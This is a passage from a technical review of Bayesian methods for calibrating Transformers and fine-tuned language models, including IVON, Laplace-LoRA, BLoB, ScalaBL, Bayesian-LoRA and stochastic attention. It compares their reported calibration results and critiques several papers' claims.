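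The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the results on the test questions. IVON also scored higher when they chose the threshold on separate data and subtracted 100 points for each wrong answer. On a second task, which asks whether a statement about a pair of images is true, dropout was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.017 against IVON's 0.029, but IVON again had higher coverage, 49% against 45%. When the researchers mixed in harder questions from another dataset, accuracy fell equally for all methods and IVON stayed better calibrated than AdamW.

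With a perfect ranking, a model with 79% accuracy could answer about 79% of the questions at this error limit, so a coverage of 37% means many confident errors remain. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found IVON harder to tune than AdamW. The starting value of $h$ matters most. In the CIFAR-10 test with 12 starting widths, accuracy ranged from 10% to 93% depending on this value.

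### Does IVON refute the earlier failures?

IVON is a counterexample to the broad claim that mean-field VI over all the weights cannot train a large Transformer well. It uses the same family of distributions as the methods that failed and, with $\lambda=N$, the same objective. It does not contradict the theorems, because GPT-2 does not meet their conditions. Foong and colleagues' result about gaps between clusters is about networks with a single hidden layer, and in a toy example IVON produced higher uncertainty between clusters.

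The successful experiments also changed other things besides the optimizer. Shen and colleagues set the prior by tuning the weight decay, started from narrower distributions and limited the size of each step. When fine-tuning Transformers on very small datasets, they sometimes raised $\lambda$ above $N$, which makes the posterior cold. Training Cinquin and colleagues' digit classifier with IVON under its original prior would help separate the optimizer's effect from the effects of these other changes.

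There is less evidence at larger scale. The largest model in these studies is still the 2018 translation model, which has no calibration figures. Wieczorek and colleagues cite three extensions of IVON from 2025. Cong and colleagues used IVON to train LoRA adapters, which are small updates to a frozen model, and Daheim and colleagues applied it to text generation. Li and colleagues reduced the computation needed for sampling by propagating the variances through the network in a single pass.

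A posterior over all the weights narrows as the amount of training data grows. In IVON's formula, a weight with a curvature of 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.045 after training on 50,000 examples and 0.0045 after 5 million, if the weight decay is negligible. Averaging predictions over draws from the posterior should therefore change a model's confidence less after pretraining on billions of tokens than after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

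## Putting a distribution over the weights of a fine-tuning adapter

Since 2023, several groups have put distributions on only the small set of weights that people train when they adapt a large language model to a task. On multiple-choice questions, the best of these methods reduce the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning by about 70%. Temperature scaling achieves most of that reduction in the fairest comparison, and an ensemble of three does about as well on the largest model tested.

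### Why fine-tuning suits Bayesian inference

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian inference has clearer advantages in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones usually are not. Fine-tuning data are also scarce, and a posterior is meant for such cases. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so a developer can use a more computationally demanding method. The argument applies to supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, not to the overconfidence that reinforcement learning produces.

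Their results show how overconfident ordinary fine-tuning can make a model. The small version of WinoGrande has 640 training questions, each asking which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. Llama-2-7B was trained on each question about 31 times, over 5,000 steps of four questions each. It then answered 67.4% of the test questions correctly with an ECE of 0.312, which implies an average confidence close to 0.99. Its NLL was 3.15, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each option a probability of one half. Carrell and colleagues' account predicts this pattern for a network that has memorized its training data.

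Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the posterior small enough to work with. It freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains only the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If the layer's input and output each have 4,096 numbers and the rank is 8, $B$ is a 4,096 × 8 matrix and $A$ is 8 × 4,096. Each has 32,768 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million adapter parameters in a model with 7 billion parameters.

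A posterior over the adapter treats the pretrained weights $W_0$ as known, so it can represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning examples imply, but not about facts the model failed to learn in pretraining.

### Laplace-LoRA: a Gaussian from the curvature

Laplace-LoRA, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves fine-tuning unchanged. Once training ends, it places a Gaussian around the trained adapter weights $\hat\theta$, with covariance

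$$\Sigma = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad F=\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)^\top\big].$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, estimates the curvature of the training loss, and $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the variance of the prior. For a single weight, this gives the same balance between curvature and prior as variational inference. Laplace-LoRA is Bayesian but not variational, because it computes the distribution's width from the curvature at one point instead of searching a family of distributions.

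With 6 million parameters, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. The method keeps only the correlations within each adapter matrix and builds them from two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One table in each pair is still 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix, so the method stores a low-rank approximation of that table. When Yang and colleagues dropped all the correlations, calibration no longer improved consistently.

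To make a prediction, the method treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights near $\hat\theta$. The logits are then Gaussian, with mean equal to the trained network's logits and covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to the adapter weights. The method draws logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw, and averages the probabilities.

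Suppose an adapter has two independent weights with variances 1 and 4, and two questions both have a margin of 4 between two options. For the first question, the margin's gradient is (2, 1), so the margin's variance is $2^2\cdot1+1^2\cdot4=8$ and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.88. For the second, the gradient is (0.2, 0.1), so the variance is 0.08 and the confidence stays at 0.98. Temperature scaling would give both questions the same confidence.

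Yang and colleagues compared the two corrections on six tasks, using a fifth of the training data to fit the temperature and the prior. The tasks were two sizes of WinoGrande, two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), another set of science questions (OpenBookQA), and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
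|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 75.7% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.6% | 0.173 | 1.31 |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 75.7% | 0.152 | 1.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |

Temperature scaling achieved nearly 90% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in ECE. Laplace-LoRA's practical advantage is that it can choose its prior from the training data alone, by maximizing an estimate of the evidence $p(\mathcal{D})$. With its prior chosen this way, Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE on the small WinoGrande set from 0.312 to 0.021, while an ensemble of three separately trained adapters reached only 0.247.

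The choice of prior matters a great deal because the Fisher information nearly vanishes in an overfitted model. A training question with two options contributes to the Fisher information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence. This factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Once the model has memorized its training questions, the data hardly constrain the Gaussian, so $\lambda$ largely determines its width.

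This may explain why Laplace-LoRA did badly in some later tests. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reports that on ARC-Easy, with the newer Qwen2.5-7B, it had an ECE of 0.338 and an accuracy of 95.3%. Because the model was wrong on only 4.7% of questions, overconfidence can account for at most 0.047 of the ECE. Nearly all of the calibration error was therefore underconfidence, which means the Gaussian was too wide.

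Fitting the Gaussian added 2% to 14% to the training time and 1% to 4% to the memory. Those runs computed the curvature ten times, though once would be enough. Prediction is more demanding because each new question requires a backward pass to compute $J$.

Yang and colleagues also took adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU. Accuracy was only about 42%. The average ECE was 0.355 for plain LoRA, 0.315 for the ensemble of three and 0.210 for Laplace-LoRA, so even the best method was seriously overconfident.

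### BLoB: learning the variances during training

Laplace-LoRA can't improve the weights it starts from. Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation (BLoB; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the means and variances together during fine-tuning. It gives each entry of $A$ an independent Gaussian with mean $M_{kj}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{kj}$, and maximizes the ELBO.

Each entry of the matrix $B$ has a single value rather than a distribution. $B$ starts at zero, and if it were random too, the product of two noisy matrices would make the model's outputs fluctuate heavily early in training. Keeping $B$ deterministic also halves the number of extra parameters.

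Independent entries in $A$ still produce correlated entries in $W$, because

$$W_{ij}=W_{0,ij}+\sum_k B_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

If column $k$ of $B$ has the values 2 and 3 in two rows, a change of 0.1 in $A_{kj}$ moves the entries of $W$ in those rows of column $j$ by 0.2 and 0.3. BLoB can therefore represent some correlations that a mean-field distribution over the full matrix can't.

The prior on each entry of $A$ is a Gaussian with mean zero, so the prior on $W$ is centered on the pretrained weights. Cinquin and colleagues' objection to priors taken from trained weights does not apply here, because the pretraining data are separate from the fine-tuning data. The spread of the prior on $W$ is less conventional, because it depends on $B$, which is learned from the fine-tuning data.

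If every question in a training batch uses the same sampled weights, the questions' gradients share the same noise, and averaging over the batch does not remove it. BLoB uses flipout, which multiplies the shared noise by random signs that differ between questions. This gives each question its own perturbation with little extra computation, so one draw per training step is enough.

On the same six tasks with Llama-2-7B, BLoB with ten draws reduced the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.051 and the NLL from 1.53 to 0.53, while accuracy stayed at about 77.6%. An ensemble of three adapters had an ECE of about 0.19, no better than plain LoRA. With only its mean weights at prediction time, BLoB had an accuracy of 78.7% and an ECE of 0.121. Training with noise accounts for a little under half of the improvement in ECE, and averaging the draws for the rest.

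Ordinary Bayes by Backprop, applied to the same matrix $A$, reduced the average ECE only to 0.152. On the small WinoGrande set, its accuracy averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points across runs, so some runs barely beat guessing. As with IVON, the training method mattered as much as the choice of a Gaussian.

BLoB had less of an advantage under distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on college chemistry and physics questions. The average ECE was 0.257 for plain LoRA, 0.148 for the ensemble, 0.140 for BLoB and 0.123 for Laplace-LoRA. Their main comparisons do not include temperature scaling.

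### Training-free Bayesianization: adding noise to a finished adapter

Many developers already have a trained adapter and don't want to train it again. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add noise to such an adapter and look for the largest amount it can tolerate. The method uses a single noise level $\sigma_q$ for the whole network and solves

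$$\max\ \sigma_q \quad\text{such that}\quad \big|\ell(\sigma_q)-\ell(0)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the NLL on some of the training data and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, set to 0.3% of the original NLL. The search tries a value in the middle of a range, halves the range according to the result, and repeats this up to five times. It needs only forward passes.

If every entry of $A$ had noise of the same size, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ would double the effect of the noise, even though it leaves the adapter's noise-free output unchanged. The method avoids this by using the singular value decomposition $B=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ to rewrite the adapter with factors $B'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A'=V^\top A$. It then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$ to each entry in row $i$ of $A'$. Multiplying by $B'$ scales that row by $d_i$, so the noise in $W$ has size $\sigma_q$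 in all the directions the adapter can change.

Shi and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a form of variational inference, provided that the loss curves upward as noise increases and the prior is wide enough. For every weight on the KL term, some tolerance gives the same answer. The theorem does not show which tolerance corresponds to Bayes' rule, so the 0.3% tolerance remains a choice. It is also very tight for a badly overfitted adapter. If the training NLL is 0.01, the noise may change it by only 0.00003, so the paper suggests a larger tolerance in such cases.

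The gains on ordinary adapters were moderate. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.098 to 0.072 on OpenBookQA. Adding noise to the mean weights of a BLoB adapter gave the best results on these tasks, with ECEs of 0.065 and 0.027, but the adapter must first be trained with BLoB. An ordinary adapter trained on all six tasks together did much better than the other ordinary adapters, with ECE falling from 0.047 to 0.011 and accuracy dropping by a quarter of a percentage point.

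Shi and colleagues describe their method as more efficient than LoRA fine-tuning, but their timings cover only the search, which starts from a finished adapter. On BoolQ, training a plain adapter took 6,489 seconds and the fastest search took 908, a total of 7,397. BLoB took 7,251 seconds from start to finish. With adapter training included, BLoB was faster on five of the six tasks, taking 8% to 21% longer than plain LoRA.

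Prediction with ten draws took 1,114 seconds on the combined test set, compared with 118 for the plain adapter. Adding noise only to the last layer cut the time to 182 seconds, because the draws could share the computation in the earlier layers. The ECE was still 0.011.

### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per matrix

BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters when the base model is Qwen2.5-7B. Samplawski and colleagues reduce this to 912 with ScalaBL, which places a short random vector $s$ between the two factors:

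$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A.$$

At rank 8, $s$ has eight entries, each with a learned mean and standard deviation, which adds 16 parameters for each of the 57 matrices the adapter modifies. A draw of $s$ strengthens or weakens the eight directions the adapter has learned, but can't introduce new ones. If $A$ maps an input to zero, every draw gives the same result, so the method could in principle miss uncertainty about inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. BLoB's noise in $A$ does affect such inputs.

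Samplawski and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the usual six tasks, with ten draws for BLoB and ScalaBL. The table gives averages.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B NLL | 32B accuracy | 32B ECE | 32B NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 87.9% | 0.101 | 0.88 | 93.1% | 0.051 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of three | 88.2% | 0.090 | 0.60 | 93.3% | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| BLoB | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.29 | 92.6% | 0.040 | 0.25 |
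| ScalaBL | 87.6% | 0.040 | 0.30 | 92.4% | 0.044 | 0.27 |

ScalaBL performed nearly as well as BLoB with a tiny fraction of the extra parameters. This saves little memory, because BLoB's 1.6 million extra parameters are only 0.02% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods need ten passes for each answer. Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on the 32-billion-parameter model, even on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

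On the larger model, the Bayesian methods lost nearly all their advantage over simpler ones. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of the six tasks and was slightly more accurate on average. Samplawski and colleagues object that ensembles use far more resources. This is true of training, which takes three runs, but the two extra adapters add only 0.06% to the size of the base model, and prediction needs three passes instead of ten.

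If nearly all of plain LoRA's calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.98 at both model sizes, and its ECE was lower on the larger model because that model was right more often. On harder questions, the same level of confidence would presumably produce larger calibration errors.

On chemistry and physics, 7B adapters trained on OpenBookQA had an average ECE of 0.233 with plain LoRA, 0.184 with the ensemble, and 0.166 with both BLoB and ScalaBL. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest, 0.131, but was also the least accurate on both subjects.

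### Bayesian-LoRA and its 84% reduction

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both adapter factors random but control each through a much smaller random matrix $U$, with nine rows and nine columns. Two learned matrices expand $U$ into the mean of the factor:

$$A \approx T_r\,U\,T_c + \text{noise},$$

and the same construction gives $B$. Sparse Gaussian processes use a similar device. The method also passes $U$ through a normalizing flow, an invertible function that lets its distribution take shapes other than a Gaussian. If the distribution of $U$ shrinks to a point and the noise vanishes, the update becomes an ordinary LoRA update.

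Training maximizes an ELBO, but the settings limit the distribution's width by capping the noise scale at 0.03 and the standard deviation of $U$ at 0.1. With no data, the KL term would push the noise scale toward 1, so the model's confidence probably depends on these caps as well as on the data and the prior.

The abstract reports reductions in ECE of up to 84%. That figure comes from the small WinoGrande set, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049. The table shows results for all six tasks with Llama-2-7B.

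| Task | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.049 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
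| Average | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

The headline figure is arithmetically correct, but it compares the method with uncorrected LoRA on the task most favorable to the method. The average reduction is 72% relative to uncorrected LoRA and 21% relative to temperature scaling, which does better than the method on both ARC tasks.

Bayesian-LoRA's NLL of 0.79 on WinoGrande is another reason to doubt its result there. This is worse than the 0.68 from temperature scaling and the 0.69 from giving both options equal probability. With an ECE of 0.049, the NLL could be that high only if the model was extremely confident in a few wrong answers. Averaged over the six tasks, Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy, 78.0%, and an NLL of 0.56, between BLoB's 0.53 and Laplace-LoRA's 0.57.

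Lin and colleagues probably took their ECE figures for the earlier methods from Yang and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' papers, since the figures match to the last digit, standard deviations included. Yet they write that all methods shared the same data splits and hyperparameters. Bayesian-LoRA also used label smoothing, which can reduce confidence by itself, and adapted a different set of matrices. When the researchers shrank the randomness almost to zero on OpenBookQA, the ECE was 0.098, the same as for plain LoRA. If that run also used label smoothing, smoothing does not explain the gain on that task.

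The method increases the number of trainable parameters from 4.5 million to 4.9 million and the training time by 23%. In the paper's timings, prediction with four draws took 2.8 times as long as with plain LoRA, compared with 4.4 times for Laplace-LoRA and 6.3 times for BLoB with four draws.

### How far the evidence reaches

Differences of a few hundredths in ECE mean little on tests this small. ARC-Challenge has about 300 test questions, so chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.06 if its answers were spread evenly over ten confidence bins. Repeating the training with new random seeds does not remove this error, because every run uses the same test questions.

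Tuning the hyperparameters can also change the ranking. When Lin and colleagues searched for better learning rates and weight decays, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.027 on the small WinoGrande set but rose from 0.030 to 0.079 on the medium one. The averages for Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA differ by only 0.003.

The main results for BLoB, training-free Bayesianization and ScalaBL omit temperature scaling. Where researchers included it, it stayed better calibrated under distribution shift than its assumptions would suggest. Lin and colleagues report results for adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested on the four groups of MMLU subjects. The average ECE was 0.182 with temperature scaling, 0.192 with BLoB, 0.172 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.152 with Bayesian-LoRA. The temperature scaling results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.05. On the two ARC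 sets, which are more similar to OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA had a clearer lead over temperature scaling, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.079.

Almost all of these tests score the probability of a single short answer, such as a letter or "Yes". Wang et al. and Samplawski et al. both list this as a limitation. Lin et al. also fine-tuned two larger models on mathematics problems that require written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ECE was 0.122 with plain fine-tuning, 0.107 with temperature scaling, 0.071 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.063 with Bayesian-LoRA.

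Temperature scaling did much worse here than on multiple-choice questions, though the comparison has a flaw. Accuracy changed slightly for both models, and temperature scaling can't cause that when a model always chooses its most probable token, as these did, so the runs must have differed in some other way. In addition, the ECE measures the calibration of the probabilities for the reasoning text. A model can be well calibrated on each word of a solution and still give no reliable sign of whether its final answer is right.

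A test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 has the same limit. With Qwen3-14B, plain LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA each solved 24 problems, with an ECE of 0.113 for plain LoRA and 0.053 for Bayesian-LoRA. The model's ECE before fine-tuning was 0.091, so plain LoRA made calibration slightly worse and Bayesian-LoRA improved it.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Samplawski and colleagues say frontier models have over a trillion. ScalaBL's extra parameters would remain negligible at that size, but every draw would need a full pass through the model. An ensemble of three adapters would need fewer passes, and temperature scaling would need only one.

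## Putting a distribution over the attention weights

An attention-level method keeps each trained parameter at a single value and makes the attention weights random. Such methods train reliably on small Transformers where variational inference over all the parameters failed, but they have improved calibration only slightly.

Attention weights are usually far fewer than parameters, which is one reason to put the distribution over them. BERT-base, a 2018 language model, has 110 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a sentence of 20 tokens, its 144 heads compute 20 × 20 × 144 = 57,600 attention weights. This count grows with the square of the text's length, so the advantage disappears for long texts. At 1,000 tokens, a model with the same number of layers and heads would compute 144 million attention weights.

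A prior on attention weights is also easier to interpret, because it describes how evenly a token should divide its attention, while a prior on one entry of $W_Q$ has no obvious meaning. When Cinquin and colleagues sampled attention weights from the prior in an untrained digit classifier, the entropy of its predictions stayed near the maximum. The attention prior may not be the only cause, because the other parameters were no longer random, and the small starting values that networks normally use tend to give even predictions.

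### One token attending to three others

Suppose a token has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three other tokens. The softmax turns these scores into unnormalized weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three tokens' values are the single numbers 3, 1 and −2, the output is 2.06.

A random draw might multiply the unnormalized weights by 0.7, 1.3 and 1. The attention weights then become 0.53, 0.36 and 0.10, and the output falls to 1.76. The draw changes only how much each of the three values contributes to the output. Later layers process the new output with the same parameters, and the model averages the final probabilities over several draws.

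A network computes new attention weights for every input, so each input has its own posterior over them. Fitting each posterior separately would be slow, so the network computes an approximate distribution from the queries and keys. Because each distribution applies to only one input, more training data does not automatically narrow it the way it would narrow a posterior over parameters.

### Bayesian attention modules

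Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, draw each unnormalized weight from a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, then

$$S_{ij}=e^{s_{ij}}\,\frac{\big(-\log(1-\epsilon)\big)^{1/k}}{\Gamma(1+1/k)}, \qquad W_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_l S_{il}}.$$

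The gamma function $\Gamma$ supplies a constant that makes the average of $S_{ij}$ equal to $e^{s_{ij}}$. $k$ controls the noise, and the formula approaches ordinary attention as $k$ grows. The alternative, a lognormal distribution, amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the score. Both formulas are smooth functions of the score and a random number, so ordinary backpropagation can train the network through them.

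Training maximizes an ELBO for each example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(S\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,S)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(S\mid x)\,\|\,p(S\mid x)\big).$$

The prior $p(S\mid x)$ depends on the keys but not the queries. In image captioning, for example, the keys come from regions of the picture, so the prior can favor important regions before the model has written anything. The queries then adapt the attention to each word. Fan and colleagues pair the Weibull with a gamma prior because the KL divergence between them has an exact formula. When they estimated the divergence entirely by sampling, training became unstable.

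The distribution $q$ is only loosely a posterior. A real posterior over the attention weights would depend on the correct answer $y$, which is unavailable at test time, so $q$ uses only the input. Fan and colleagues also choose $k$ by hand, so the ELBO can change the average attention but not how noisy each unnormalized weight is relative to its mean.

They fine-tuned ALBERT, a version of BERT that shares parameters between layers, on ten language tasks, eight of which are in the table. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for a correlation on CoLA and the share of exactly matching answers on SQuAD. "Noise" is the standard deviation of an unnormalized weight divided by its mean, calculated from $k$.

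| Task | $k$ | Noise | Ordinary attention | Bayesian attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 5 | 23% | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | 10 | 12% | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1, reading comprehension | 10 | 12% | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 100 | 1.3% | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 500 | 0.3% | 90.9 | 91.5 |
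| RTE, a smaller implication task | 1,000 | 0.1% | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 1,000 | 0.1% | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions | 2,000 | 0.06% | 78.8 | 79.0 |

These results do not test calibration. Fan and colleagues replaced the random weights with their averages at test time, which turns the layer back into ordinary attention, so any gain came from training. The noise probably contributed little, because even on MRPC, where the gain was largest, it would change an attention weight of 0.67 by only about 0.004. The KL penalty or the extra tuning may have mattered more.

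Fan and colleagues tested uncertainty on questions about pictures. They counted a prediction as good if it was right and certain or wrong and uncertain, where "certain" meant that the top two answers differed significantly across draws. The share of good predictions rose from 70.0% to 71.2% with a distribution over the attention weights. A model that was certain of everything would score about 67%, which is its accuracy. Both models also used dropout at test time, and with $k=1000$ dropout must have supplied nearly all the randomness. When the same group later tested a smaller model, the gain was only 0.05 points.

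More noise can hurt accuracy. *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (2021) reports that with Gumbel-softmax, another way of adding noise to attention scores, settings that gave good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data made predictions on familiar data worse. The paper proposes a hierarchical version to improve this trade-off.

### Letting the noise vary

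Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, replace the hand-set $k$ with a value for each pair of tokens:

$$k_{ij}=\rho\,\log\!\big(1+e^{f(h)_{ij}}\big)+e^{s_{ij}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a constant, $f$ is a small linear layer and $h$ is a set of hidden values. The network computes $h$ from the attention scores in the first layer and passes it from the top layer down to the bottom. It then draws attention weights layer by layer, from first to last, so each draw affects the queries, keys and noise levels in the layers above. The prior is a matching chain of gamma distributions.

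Because $k_{ij}$ includes $e^{s_{ij}}$, pairs with higher scores get less noise relative to the mean. If the first term is 1 in the three-token example, the noise is 14%, 30% and 52% of the mean for scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first term keeps $k_{ij}$ away from zero, where a Weibull distribution becomes extremely skewed. This may be why accuracy on the picture questions fell from 67% to 45% when Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero.

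The table gives the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa, averaged over three language tasks. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text. Each model was tested on data like its fine-tuning data and on a shifted dataset. For example, models fine-tuned on pairs of Quora questions were also tested on Twitter paraphrases.

| Model and test data | Ordinary attention | Bayesian attention modules | Belief network |
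|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, familiar | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| BERT, shifted | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.081 |
| RoBERTa, familiar | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa, shifted | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

The belief network had a lower ECE than ordinary attention in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was RoBERTa on familiar implication questions, where ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.026. The earlier modules made calibration worse in three comparisons.

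Higher accuracy could explain most of the calibration improvement on shifted data. The belief network raised average accuracy there by 1.1 percentage points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa, and lowered ECE by 1.3 and 1.1 points. If the models were overconfident and their average confidence stayed the same, the accuracy gain alone would reduce ECE by nearly that much. The comparison also omits temperature scaling.

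Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computation as slight, but in their ALBERT timings, training steps took 58% longer than with ordinary attention. Steps with the earlier modules took 35% longer.

### Dirichlet and Gaussian attention

A Dirichlet distribution produces positive shares that add to 1, so it needs no separate normalization. Cinquin and colleagues center it on the ordinary attention row $A_i$ and multiply that row by a sharpness $a$:

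$$W_i\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(a A_i), \qquad \mathbb{V}[W_{ij}]=\frac{A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})}{a+1}.$$

The mean of the draws is the ordinary row of attention weights, and $a$ determines how much the draws vary around it. The table gives the standard deviation of each weight in the three-token example.

| Sharpness | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.24 | Weight 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
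| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Training learns $a$ by maximizing an ELBO, which requires knowing how a draw would change if $a$ changed slightly. To make a draw, the network samples an independent gamma variable with shape $aA_{ij}$ for each token and divides these variables by their sum. A gamma variable has no simple formula like $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, so Cinquin and colleagues use implicit differentiation. They hold the draw at the same percentile while the shape changes. The median of a gamma variable, for example, moves from 0.69 to 1.68 as its shape goes from 1 to 2, so a draw at the median would move by that amount. If $F(z\mid\alpha)$ is the probability of a value below $z$ and $g$ is the density, keeping $F$ constant gives

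$$\frac{dz}{d\alpha}=-\frac{1}{g(z\mid\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial F(z\mid\alpha)}{\partial\alpha}.$$

They also tested Gaussian attention, which adds Gaussian noise of learned variance to the scores. In a second version of each method, the network computes the sharpness or variance from the input. These are the results for the same small Transformers as in their weight-space experiments:

| Method | Tagging accuracy | Tagging ECE | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ECE |
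|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.971 | 0.030 | 0.979 | 0.022 |
| Gaussian attention | 0.969 | 0.027 | 0.979 | 0.023 |
| Gaussian, input-dependent | 0.969 | 0.027 | 0.977 | 0.025 |
| Dirichlet attention | 0.968 | 0.029 | 0.974 | 0.031 |
| Dirichlet, input-dependent | 0.969 | 0.028 | 0.977 | 0.028 |

Both methods avoided the collapse that Gaussian VI over all the weights had suffered on MNIST, but neither improved calibration on both tasks. Dirichlet attention reduced the ECE from 0.030 to 0.029 on tagging but raised it from 0.022 to 0.031 on MNIST. Making the noise depend on the input helped Dirichlet attention slightly and made Gaussian attention worse on MNIST.

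Dirichlet attention had the best likelihood on both synthetic time series. On the first series, however, its squared error in predicting the variance was 0.430, compared with 0.014 for ordinary training, so its better likelihood there did not come from estimating the uncertainty more accurately.

### Adding noise after training

Some methods randomize attention in a model that has already been trained. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) treat each attention row as a probability distribution over tokens, sample from it repeatedly, and use each token's share of the draws as its new weight. Ten draws from the row in the example might give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One parameter controls the noise, and they fit it after training. On weather forecasts, time series and a regression task, they report the best calibration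 among the methods compared, with nearly a thousand times less computation for fitting than the next-best method. All of these tasks involve predicting quantities, so the results do not show whether the method corrects a classifier's confidence.

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to adjust the attention of a fine-tuned classifier. UAT-LITE is not a full variational posterior: it has no prior over attention weights and does not maximize an ELBO. It works as follows:

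1. The model runs the same input several times, usually ten, with a new dropout mask each time.
2. For each token, the method calculates the standard deviation of every embedding entry across the passes so far, and averages these into an uncertainty score $U_i$.
3. In the next pass, it multiplies token $i$'s attention scores by $e^{-\lambda U_i}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.
4. After the last pass, it averages the logits and applies the softmax.

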